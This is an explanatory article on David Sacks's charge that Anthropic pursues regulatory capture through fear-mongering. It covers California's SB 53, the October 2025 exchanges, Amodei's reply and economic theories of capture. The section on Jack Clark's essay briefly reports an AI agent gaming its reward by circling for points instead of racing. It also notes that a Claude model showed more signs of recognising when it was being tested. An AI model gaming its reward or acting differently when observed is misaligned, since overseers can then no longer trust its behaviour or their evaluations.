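# David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic uses fear-mongering for regulatory capture

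## The company, the official and the laws they disagreed about

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some firms in it, shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Sacks meant, roughly, that Anthropic was scaring lawmakers into writing rules that would suit it. Within days he added that the company was using state laws to push "woke" AI, the administration's label for AI that it says carries left-wing social views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted both charges on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment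 to American AI leadership* (2025). The dispute has continued since Sacks left that job, and in 2026 it spread to Chinese AI models and to whether the leading companies should slow down.

### Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that write and analyse text and computer code, and the chatbot of the same name. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021. They and five colleagues had left OpenAI the year before because they thought it was not committed enough to safety, according to Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*. In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that it had become the fourth most valuable private company in the world (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

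Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they were worried about AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, that this might begin within a decade, and that "we aren't confident it will go well". It also concedes that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a duty to consider both "unprecedented risks to humanity if things go badly" and unprecedented benefits if they go well.

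Anthropic sells a technology that it says could be catastrophic. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of how it governs itself, argues that effective safety research requires building the most capable models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It adds that a company that is strong both technically and commercially can start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to compete on safety. Anthropic's commercial interest makes Sacks's accusation plausible, because a charity that issued the same warnings would have no competitors to burden and no product to protect.

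Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Directors of an ordinary corporation answer to its stockholders, who elect them and can sue them. Delaware law expressly allows directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into the company's charter and the interests of people the company affects. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model because it looked dangerous, the charter would give the board a legal defense if stockholders sued.

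The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reviewed copies of Anthropic's charter documents and found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Its stated purpose today is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This is more a permission than a constraint. As Anthropic points out, the form does not make directors accountable to the general public or give them any incentive to put the public first. The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and designed it to eventually elect a majority of the board. The legal structure is some evidence of what the founders intended, but little evidence of whether a particular lobbying position serves the public or the firm.

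### David Sacks

Sacks came to government from the technology business. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. Outside the industry, people know him better as a co-host of *All-In*, a popular podcast on technology, markets and politics. He raised money for Trump's 2024 campaign, and that December the president-elect chose him for a new White House post, as *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) reported.

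"Czar" is an informal American title for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government. Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He could not issue regulations, but he helped shape the documents that set the administration's AI policy. A January 2025 executive order directed him, other White House advisers and agency heads to draw up a national plan for AI, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). The same order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so opposing such bias was already official policy nine months before Sacks made the "woke" charge against Anthropic.

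He held the post as a "special government employee", a status for people who work for the government part of the time. It let him keep private business interests, which made some critics uncomfortable. Federal rules cap such service at 130 days in any twelve months. On 26 March 2026 Sacks said his time in that status was up and he was stepping down, Reuters reported. Trump did not name a new AI czar until October, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and also put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

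Sacks stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology after he left his job as AI and crypto adviser. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, wrote that he "chairs" the council, but he shares the role with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The order that set up the council, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), gives the chair jointly to the president's science adviser and the AI and crypto adviser. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), released a day before Sacks left the adviser's job, names him and Kratsios as co-chairs.

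The council gives advice but cannot regulate, and its members serve without pay. Jacob Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the first 13 appointees were current or former chief executives of technology companies, whereas earlier councils had mixed university scientists with industry's research heads. The 13 include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, but no one from Anthropic or OpenAI. Sacks therefore now criticises Anthropic as a presidential adviser with a platform, and no longer as the official who runs AI policy from day to day.

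### Federal and state law in October 2025

When the quarrel began, Congress had passed no law that gave an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, and none that prohibited it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025); recent Congresses had mostly enacted narrower provisions. Laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products still covered companies that used AI, but no federal statute required the developer of a very powerful model to test it for catastrophic risks or to tell anyone the results.

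The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, without a federal statute, national policy came mainly from executive orders. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it is a weak way to set national policy because the next president can revoke it (Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office) and it cannot by itself cancel a state law.

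By the autumn of 2025, several states already had AI laws and others were working on theirs, Cissy Jackson wrote in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Ninety-nine senators had earlier voted against a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Some of the state efforts appear to draw on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. The most relevant law here is California's SB 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, about two weeks before Sacks's accusation.

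The White House wanted one light national rule to replace the states' rules. The legal tool for this is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. For example, if Congress required AI developers to publish a one-page safety summary and barred states from asking for more, California could no longer enforce SB 53's stricter demands. Congress can also set a federal minimum and let states go further, so a call for "a national standard" leaves open the important questions of how strict the standard would be and whether states could exceed it.

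There is a reasonable case for preemption. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it may end up building it to meet the strictest state's law, and a single large state can in effect make policy for the whole country. When he stepped down, Sacks was still calling for one standard to replace the state-by-state approach.

If Congress overrides state laws and then fails to agree on a rule of its own, there will be no rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, made this objection in the moratorium debate. The Cato Institute quotes her as saying that until Congress passes its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy online, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their children."

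### The terms in the laws

Laws like SB 53 apply to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The leading Claude and OpenAI models qualify, but a small program that sorts a company's email does not, even if it uses similar techniques. This definition is too vague for a statute because capability is hard to measure and the comparison changes every few months, so lawmakers have looked for a numerical threshold.

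The usual one is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, often given in FLOPs (floating-point operations). During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting its training data. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

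Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. Doubling the text brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. If 10,000 chips each performed a thousand trillion operations a second, they would need about four months to carry out 10^26 operations.

A threshold is the level of training compute or revenue above which a law's duties apply. SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so it would cover only the larger training run in the example. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety protocol, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Nextgov called this revenue threshold a "profit threshold" when it reported Amodei's defence of the bill, but a profit test would exempt an AI company that took in billions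 of dollars and still lost money.

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts and so know in advance which duties will apply. But it measures effort and only loosely tracks capability. When training methods improve, a developer can get a stronger model from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of whatever lawmakers were worried about when they chose it.

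The last term, open-weight model, means a model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so customers use Claude through services that Anthropic or its partners control. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports Sacks's point that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had taken Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained it further on their own data. Developers can do this on their own machines, without sending anything back to China. Open-weight models are hard to regulate because, once the weights are public, the original developer cannot recall them or monitor what people do with them.

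### What they disagreed about

The Trump administration wanted American companies to develop AI quickly, saw itself in a race with China, and thought a patchwork of state safety rules would be a handicap. Anthropic wanted the law to impose duties on the largest developers before the worst dangers arrived, and would accept state laws if Congress did not act.

Rachyl Jones (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that the company had broken with its rivals by pushing for safety regulation, and that the administration viewed it as a drag on the American lead. The two sides were closer than the language of October suggests. Anthropic also wanted America to stay ahead of China, and said publicly, including in Nextgov, that it would prefer a national standard and had backed California's bill because Congress was moving too slowly. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's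 AI Action Plan*, its response to the plan that Sacks had helped to write, welcomed the proposals on data centres, energy permits and safety testing. It also asked for strict controls on technology exports and for standards that would make AI developers more open about their work.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to act. Amodei has written that in AI's early years it was hard to persuade policymakers that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense, because the technology still looked like another consumer app. He granted that it was also hard to design good rules for effects nobody had yet seen. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", in an interview titled *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The same month, Constantin reported, he argued that developers are already disciplined without an approval process by market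 pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Liability applies after the harm, when a court can see what went wrong. That is sensible for most products, but it would work poorly if the first serious failure caused more damage than any company could pay for.

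## The exchange of October 2025

### Friction before October

Trump officials had been annoyed with Anthropic for months before Sacks posted his accusation, partly over party politics. Before the 2024 election, Amodei compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and publicly supported Kamala Harris, according to Newsio's (2025) copy of a CNBC story. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company hired several former Biden staffers in early 2025, including Tarun Chhabra, which aggravated the Trump officials who worked on AI. By June, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

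Sacks objected to the hires for more than partisan reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said that the Biden administration planned to block AI startups and leave the industry to two or three companies under tight government control. Sacks criticised Anthropic's hires after these remarks, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. To anyone who believed Andreessen, a large AI company that employed Biden's AI advisers and asked for AI rules would seem to be continuing that plan.

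Amodei and the administration also disagreed about policy. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wanted tighter restrictions than the administration did. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he had publicly criticised the administration's handling of the restrictions. In June 2025 he wrote an op-ed calling the proposed moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt".

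In September the dispute extended to the government's own use of Claude. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two senior officials who said Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement to allow uses that included surveillance of US citizens. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor could not easily switch. The officials suspected that Anthropic was enforcing its rules according to its politics. Albergotti noted that the policy had long been in effect, which counts against that suspicion. But the policy did not define "domestic surveillance", and OpenAI's equivalent banned only "unauthorized monitoring", so Anthropic had more discretion over which uses to prohibit.

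A day later *The Wall Street Journal* published a profile of Amodei. According to the summary by Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, Sacks saw Anthropic as one of a group of "AI doomers" using regulation to slow progress. The Journal's sources said Sacks took the hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. Amodei told the paper that Anthropic's aims had never had anything to do with "woke" or opposition to it. The "woke" question had therefore come up a month before Sacks made it a formal charge.

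"Doomer", the September description, is a different accusation from the one Sacks made in October. A doomer believes the warnings, perhaps too much, while a company running a "sophisticated" strategy uses them to get something. Anthropic could be doing both, since people can profit from what they sincerely believe. But evidence that it believes its warnings supports the September description and weakens the version of the October accusation in which the warnings are insincere.

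### Jack Clark's essay

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and was its head of policy in October 2025. He had been a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI. On 13 October he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. It begins with his memory of lying in bed as a child, frightened by shapes in the dark. When he turned on the light, the creatures he had feared turned out to be a lampshade or clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and the creatures are real. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince the public otherwise.

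The metaphor got most of the attention, but Clark gave reasons for it. One was "situational awareness", a model's tendency to act as though it knows what it is and what situation it is in, such as being tested. According to the system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model), signs of this had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Clark compared this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. In a preamble to the published version, he added that his argument did not depend on whether the model was truly self-aware or only imitating a person. Either way, he was frightened that nobody could fully explain or predict the behaviour.

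Clark's older example, which is easier to check, dates from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They wrote about an AI agent that was learning to play a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for its score. The agent found a barrel worth a lot of points and then drove in circles, hitting the barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, without finishing the race. Clark argued that modern language models have the same problem. Their developers want them to be helpful, but in training can only reward a measurable stand-in for helpfulness, and the models may learn to satisfy the stand-in.

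Clark also feared that AI systems would come to design their successors. He said AI was not yet improving itself but was already writing non-trivial parts of the code and training tools for later models, with growing autonomy. Two years earlier, it had only sped programmers up a little. He then went further, claiming that a system that helps to build its successor, and is increasingly self-aware, will "surely eventually" start to think about how it would like to be designed. He immediately acknowledged that no system did this today and said only that he could not rule it out, which is a much weaker claim than "surely."

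Clark's policy request was modest. He wanted AI companies to listen more, including to labour groups and religious leaders, and to spend less time persuading people of their own theories of how AI might go wrong. He urged people who worried about jobs to force the companies to share economic data, and those who worried about children's safety to force them to monitor for harm and share what they found. He wrote "Force us to publish details on this" about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what people intend.

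Sacks and his supporters can quote plenty from the essay to support his accusation. Clark told his audience that their best chance was to tell far more people about their worries. He said that public debates make more drastic policy possible than elite debates, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He also predicted that "there will surely be some crisis". Read in that order, these lines sound like a plan to spread alarm and then legislate while the public is frightened.

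Anthropic's defenders can quote the surrounding lines. Clark called himself a technology optimist, both about how far AI would go and about people's ability to make it work for them. He mentioned a crisis because he wanted a transparency system, built on what the public had asked for, to exist before one happened. The "us" in "force us" also includes Anthropic, though this point is weaker than it looks. A law that forced Anthropic to publish its data would force its competitors to publish theirs too, and whether that helps Anthropic depends on who finds it harder to comply. Still, a company that wanted to shut out newcomers would more naturally ask the government to require a licence to build AI than to require publication, which costs companies less.

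I think the essay is decent evidence that Anthropic's head of policy wanted the public to fear AI more than it did, but poor evidence of a commercial plot. Whether that fear was "appropriate", as he called it in the title, depends on the evidence about AI.

### From 14 to 20 October

Sacks replied on X the next day, 14 October, quoting Clark's post about the essay. His first sentence accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated" capture strategy built on fear. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reported his second sentence, which called the company "principally responsible" for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was harming "the startup ecosystem". In those two sentences Sacks made almost the whole accusation and gave no evidence beyond the essay.

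On Wednesday, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that Sacks's post had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and that, where it had "a slightly different view", it expressed that view factually.

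Clark also defended transparency rules, comparing them to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft and asking why AI should not have one. On X he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". The Decoder reported that he also said early openness could help AI avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that the nuclear industry got. His line about a crisis can then be read more innocently, as meaning that if some accident is coming anyway, an industry that has already been open about its risks may face calmer lawmakers afterwards. This is also a commercial reason to want mild regulation early, though it would apply to every AI company.

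In his next long post, on Thursday 16 October, Sacks denied Bloomberg's suggestion that the government was targeting Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had approved Claude for sale to all branches of government a couple of months earlier. He said Anthropic had started the fight. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* quoted him as saying this was because the company's strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". His examples, according to Newsio, were the "feudal warlord" remark, the op-eds against the moratorium and against parts of the administration's Middle East and chip export strategy, and the Biden-era hires. He told the company not to "whine to the media" about what he said was only "a policy disagreement".

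The examples support the claim that Anthropic opposed several of the administration's policies and that its chief executive disliked the president, but they are little evidence of regulatory capture. A company that wanted favourable federal rules would have good reason to flatter the people who write them, as several of Anthropic's competitors were doing. OpenAI had joined Trump to announce a huge data centre venture the day after his inauguration, and the leaders of Meta and Nvidia had courted him too. One could reply that Anthropic was trying to influence state governments, where Trump's goodwill matters less, which is at least consistent with what Sacks said on the 14th.

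Others joined in during the week, including Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, who shared one of Sacks's posts and blamed an "AI safety industrial complex". He meant safety groups and people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Nolan reported that Krishnan said they had traditionally sided with the left, were angry about losing influence, and were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. His theory differs somewhat from Sacks's because he was describing a political movement that wanted its ideas in law, which might be bad for the country without making any company richer.

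Sunny Madra, then an executive at the chip company Groq, sided with Sacks, while Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, defended Anthropic. The investor Keith Rabois asked, in effect, why Anthropic did not shut down if it believed its own warnings. Writers on AI were kinder to Clark. In *AI #138 Part 2*, thezvi called his talk "a sincere, excellent speech". On 17 October, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides had a real philosophical disagreement about the technology. In his reading, Sacks saw AI improving gradually in a competitive market, while Clark thought it too early to rule out faster and stranger progress.

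On Monday 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks’ claims* reports that he also disclosed an investment in Anthropic by Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner. Hoffman also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and complained of unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent jab at Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump ("lawfare" means using the courts as a political weapon), and Musk added, "Indeed."

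In the same exchange, Sacks made a new charge, writing that the "real issue" was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. By "backdoor" he presumably meant that Anthropic could get from a few state legislatures what it could not get from a Republican Congress. In the post, he did not name a law or clause that would make AI more left-wing.

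Nearly everyone in Monday's argument had money or office at stake, a point 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* made indirectly. It argued that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI makes AI companies seem more valuable and helps them shape the rules. But it found the argument less compelling from Sacks and Musk, who in its view had found a better way to influence regulation by working directly for the president. These interests are a fair reason to distrust the speakers, but they have no bearing on whether SB 53 favours Anthropic.

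### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei published his reply on Tuesday 21 October, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) confirms. He said he was correcting "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He did not name Sacks, mention Clark's essay or use the words "regulatory capture". The only official he quoted at length was Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that policy should maximise the good and minimise the bad. Amodei said this "perfectly captures our view".

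Amodei used much of the statement Anthropic posted to answer the charge that the company was a foe of the administration. He cited a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. He said the company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported the president's efforts to expand energy supply, and that he had met Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to work with the government, but weaker evidence about Sacks's complaint, which concerned the company's public messaging. Amodei did not address the "feudal warlord" remark.

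Amodei responded to the criticism of the Biden hires by saying that every major AI company recruits from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials. He said of the moratorium that Anthropic had objected to "a single proposed amendment" in Trump's large budget bill. This was accurate about the bill but understated the disagreement. In the same statement, he attacked the sale of American chips to China, which was another of Sacks's examples.

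Amodei responds most directly to the capture charge in the part of his statement about startups. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue and had "proposed an early version of it". He put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion, fourteen times the threshold, so the company had asked for an exemption that would not cover it. His account also supports part of Sacks's charge, because it confirms that Anthropic helped design a law that regulates it, which is necessary for capture but not sufficient.

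Amodei then denied that the company had any motive to hurt startups. He wrote that tens of thousands of them were customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This argument is persuasive for most startups, because a company that builds, say, a legal research tool on top of Claude pays Anthropic, and Anthropic wants it to grow. The argument does not cover a startup that trains its own large model to compete with Claude. Sacks referred to "the startup ecosystem" without separating these two kinds of company, and Amodei did not separate them in his answer either.

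Amodei replied to the argument that state laws would give China the lead by saying that chip sales to China were the greater danger. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue to do so. If that is true, the policy is some evidence that the company will give up money to act on its stated beliefs, at least on China.

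In response to the "woke" charge, Anthropic's statement cites studies from the Manhattan Institute and Stanford to show that Claude was not unusually biased. But Sacks had made a slightly different accusation, that Anthropic was using state laws to bring in woke AI. Whether Claude is biased is a separate question from whether a law Anthropic backs would push other models to the left. Amodei's description of SB 53 as a law about safety protocols is more relevant, though he did not connect it to the charge.

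Amodei did not directly answer two parts of the original post. He did not argue that Clark's warnings were true, or even that Clark believed them, and wrote only that the company spoke honestly about risks and benefits. He also did not say whether Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state laws, as distinct from supporting one of them. He had good practical reasons for this. Defending Clark's image of the creature in the dark would have restarted the argument about Clark, and Amodei seems to have written the statement to end an argument. Axios called it "damage control" but noted that the company had not changed its positions.

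### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much longer essay on the dangers of AI. It never mentions Sacks or uses the term "regulatory capture", but several passages bear on what Sacks had said. Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He said that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest, and that their language, reminiscent of religion or science fiction, had made a backlash certain. This brings to mind Clark's description of AI as a creature, though Amodei did not make the connection.

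He was also more open than in October about the drawbacks of regulation. He wrote that rules can destroy economic value, often backfire, and bind people who doubt the risks and might be right. He therefore wanted to start with transparency laws and add stronger ones only if the evidence of danger grew. He said Anthropic had focused on sparing smaller companies when it helped craft SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

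Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". Many people had told him that criticising the government would bring unfavourable treatment, yet the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold over the year in which it did so. The criticism therefore did not ruin the company, but the rise in valuation does not prove that the warnings were disinterested, since a cynic would say they contributed to it. Amodei also turned the accusation of capture around, writing that AI development should answer to the public interest and should not be "captured by any particular political or commercial alliance". He had in mind the ties between technology companies and the government, and critics made roughly the same complaint about Sacks.

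### The accusation in premises

Sacks never set out his case as an argument, and his posts mix several claims that need different evidence. Put in order, the capture charge has four premises:

1. Anthropic's warnings about AI are fear-mongering.
2. Anthropic is the main cause of the state AI laws.
3. Those laws burden startups more than they burden Anthropic.
4. Anthropic intends this.

The charge of 20 October adds a separate claim:

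5. The laws carry a "woke" agenda.

Fear-mongering here means spreading alarm that the speaker does not believe, or that the evidence does not support, in order to get something. So premise 1 could be true even if Clark believed everything he said, provided that he went beyond the evidence in order to get something. Premise 2 comes from Sacks's phrase "principally responsible". Premise 3 is partly a reconstruction, because Sacks wrote only that the laws were damaging startups. But he needs the comparison with Anthropic, because if a law cost Anthropic as much as it cost a newcomer, relative to their size, it would be hard to see what Anthropic had captured. Premise 4 comes from his word "strategy".

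The capture charge does not need all four premises. Even if Clark's fears are entirely justified, lawmakers could respond with a badly written law that only rich companies can obey. That could still be capture if those companies had shaped the law for themselves, so refuting premise 1 would not clear Anthropic. Premise 2 is also stronger than necessary, since a company can help to capture a law without being its main cause. But the charge is very weak without premise 3. Even with it, Sacks would have to show that the public loses overall, because a rule can be harder on small companies and still be worth having, as many rules on medicines and aircraft are.

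Sacks has since loosened premise 4. In March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons and not to shut out competitors. "Regardless", he said, it was a form of regulatory capture, because it helps big companies and "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", MRC Free Speech America reported. This position is easier to defend than his October one because it doesn't depend on what Anthropic's executives were thinking. It is also a much milder accusation, since most readers of the first post would have taken a strategy to mean more than backing a law out of conviction and happening to benefit from it.

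Premise 5 is independent of the others, because a law could favour large companies without having a political slant, and vice versa. The two charges also suggest different motives, one commercial and one ideological, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Sacks has kept making both charges, as Fortune (2026) noted in June.

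## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

### Why a company might want regulation

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, gives the classic explanation of why companies, which usually complain about regulation, might seek it. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can force people to do things, which no company can, and an industry may want to use that power to get subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine).

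Stigler thought an industry would often prefer rules that keep out competitors over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote. The public tolerates such rules because the cost to each voter is small and hard to see. By Stigler's figures, limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but few voters had as much reason to study the limits as the oil companies did.

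His most telling example is from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads cannot explain the difference, since a truck of a given weight does the same damage however many stations it serves. The details of a rule can therefore be good evidence of whose interests its drafters had in mind.

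Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. An exemption for small firms is therefore fairly common in politics, and it does not show that large firms did not influence the rest of the rule.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it is now hard to discuss the idea without mentioning him.

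Bruce Yandle, another economist, came to a similar view while reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported the laws because they could sell more illegal liquor when the legal sellers were closed.

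The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. Sacks's charge is more unusual, because it would make Anthropic both the Baptist and the bootlegger. In Yandle's story, the Baptists need not be lying, or even wrong about drink. A bootlegger's support for a law is a good reason to read it carefully, but the law may still be good.

### Raising rivals' costs

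A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go bankrupt. The large firm sells more than its victims, so it loses money faster. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, and can work even if the rivals survive, because firms with higher costs tend to produce less. The paper's examples include a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

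The condition for this to pay is simple. A firm's profit is

profit = (price − average cost) × quantity sold

If a firm sells the same quantity, a rule raises its profit only when it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) derived this result for regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*. The price rises because the firm's rivals cut back or leave, and it rises less when customers can easily do without the product. They argued that if a rule could not plausibly raise both rivals' costs and its supporters' profits, one can rule out this kind of self-interest as the explanation for the rule.

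Salop and colleagues also explained why newcomers make better targets than established firms. An established firm has already paid for its equipment and would lose a lot if a rule drove it out, so it will spend heavily to stop the rule. A company that has not yet started has less to lose and will spend less to fight it. This helps Sacks's case, since the startups that a badly designed AI law could hurt most may not exist yet and so cannot lobby against it.

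The effect on competition also depends on whether a cost is fixed or variable. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which grow with each unit a firm sells. A safety report is closer to a fixed cost, because it costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million. A rival that stays in business after paying for the report can serve its next customer as cheaply as before, so it has little reason to raise its price. A fixed cost therefore helps a large firm mainly by making competitors close or discouraging new ones from starting.

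### An invented example

Suppose the AI industry has three firms, and a law requires each to write, publish and update a safety plan, which costs $10 million a year regardless of the firm's size. A second version of the law exempts firms with less than $300 million in annual revenue.

| Firm | Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $5 billion | $10 million (0.2% of revenue) | $10 million (0.2%) |
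| Medium | $400 million | $10 million (2.5%) | $10 million (2.5%) |
| Small | $100 million | $10 million (10%) | nothing |

Without the exemption, the small firm pays fifty times the share of its revenue that the large firm pays. That is unfair in one sense, but it does not yet help the large firm, which is $10 million a year poorer if all three firms stay open and keep their customers.

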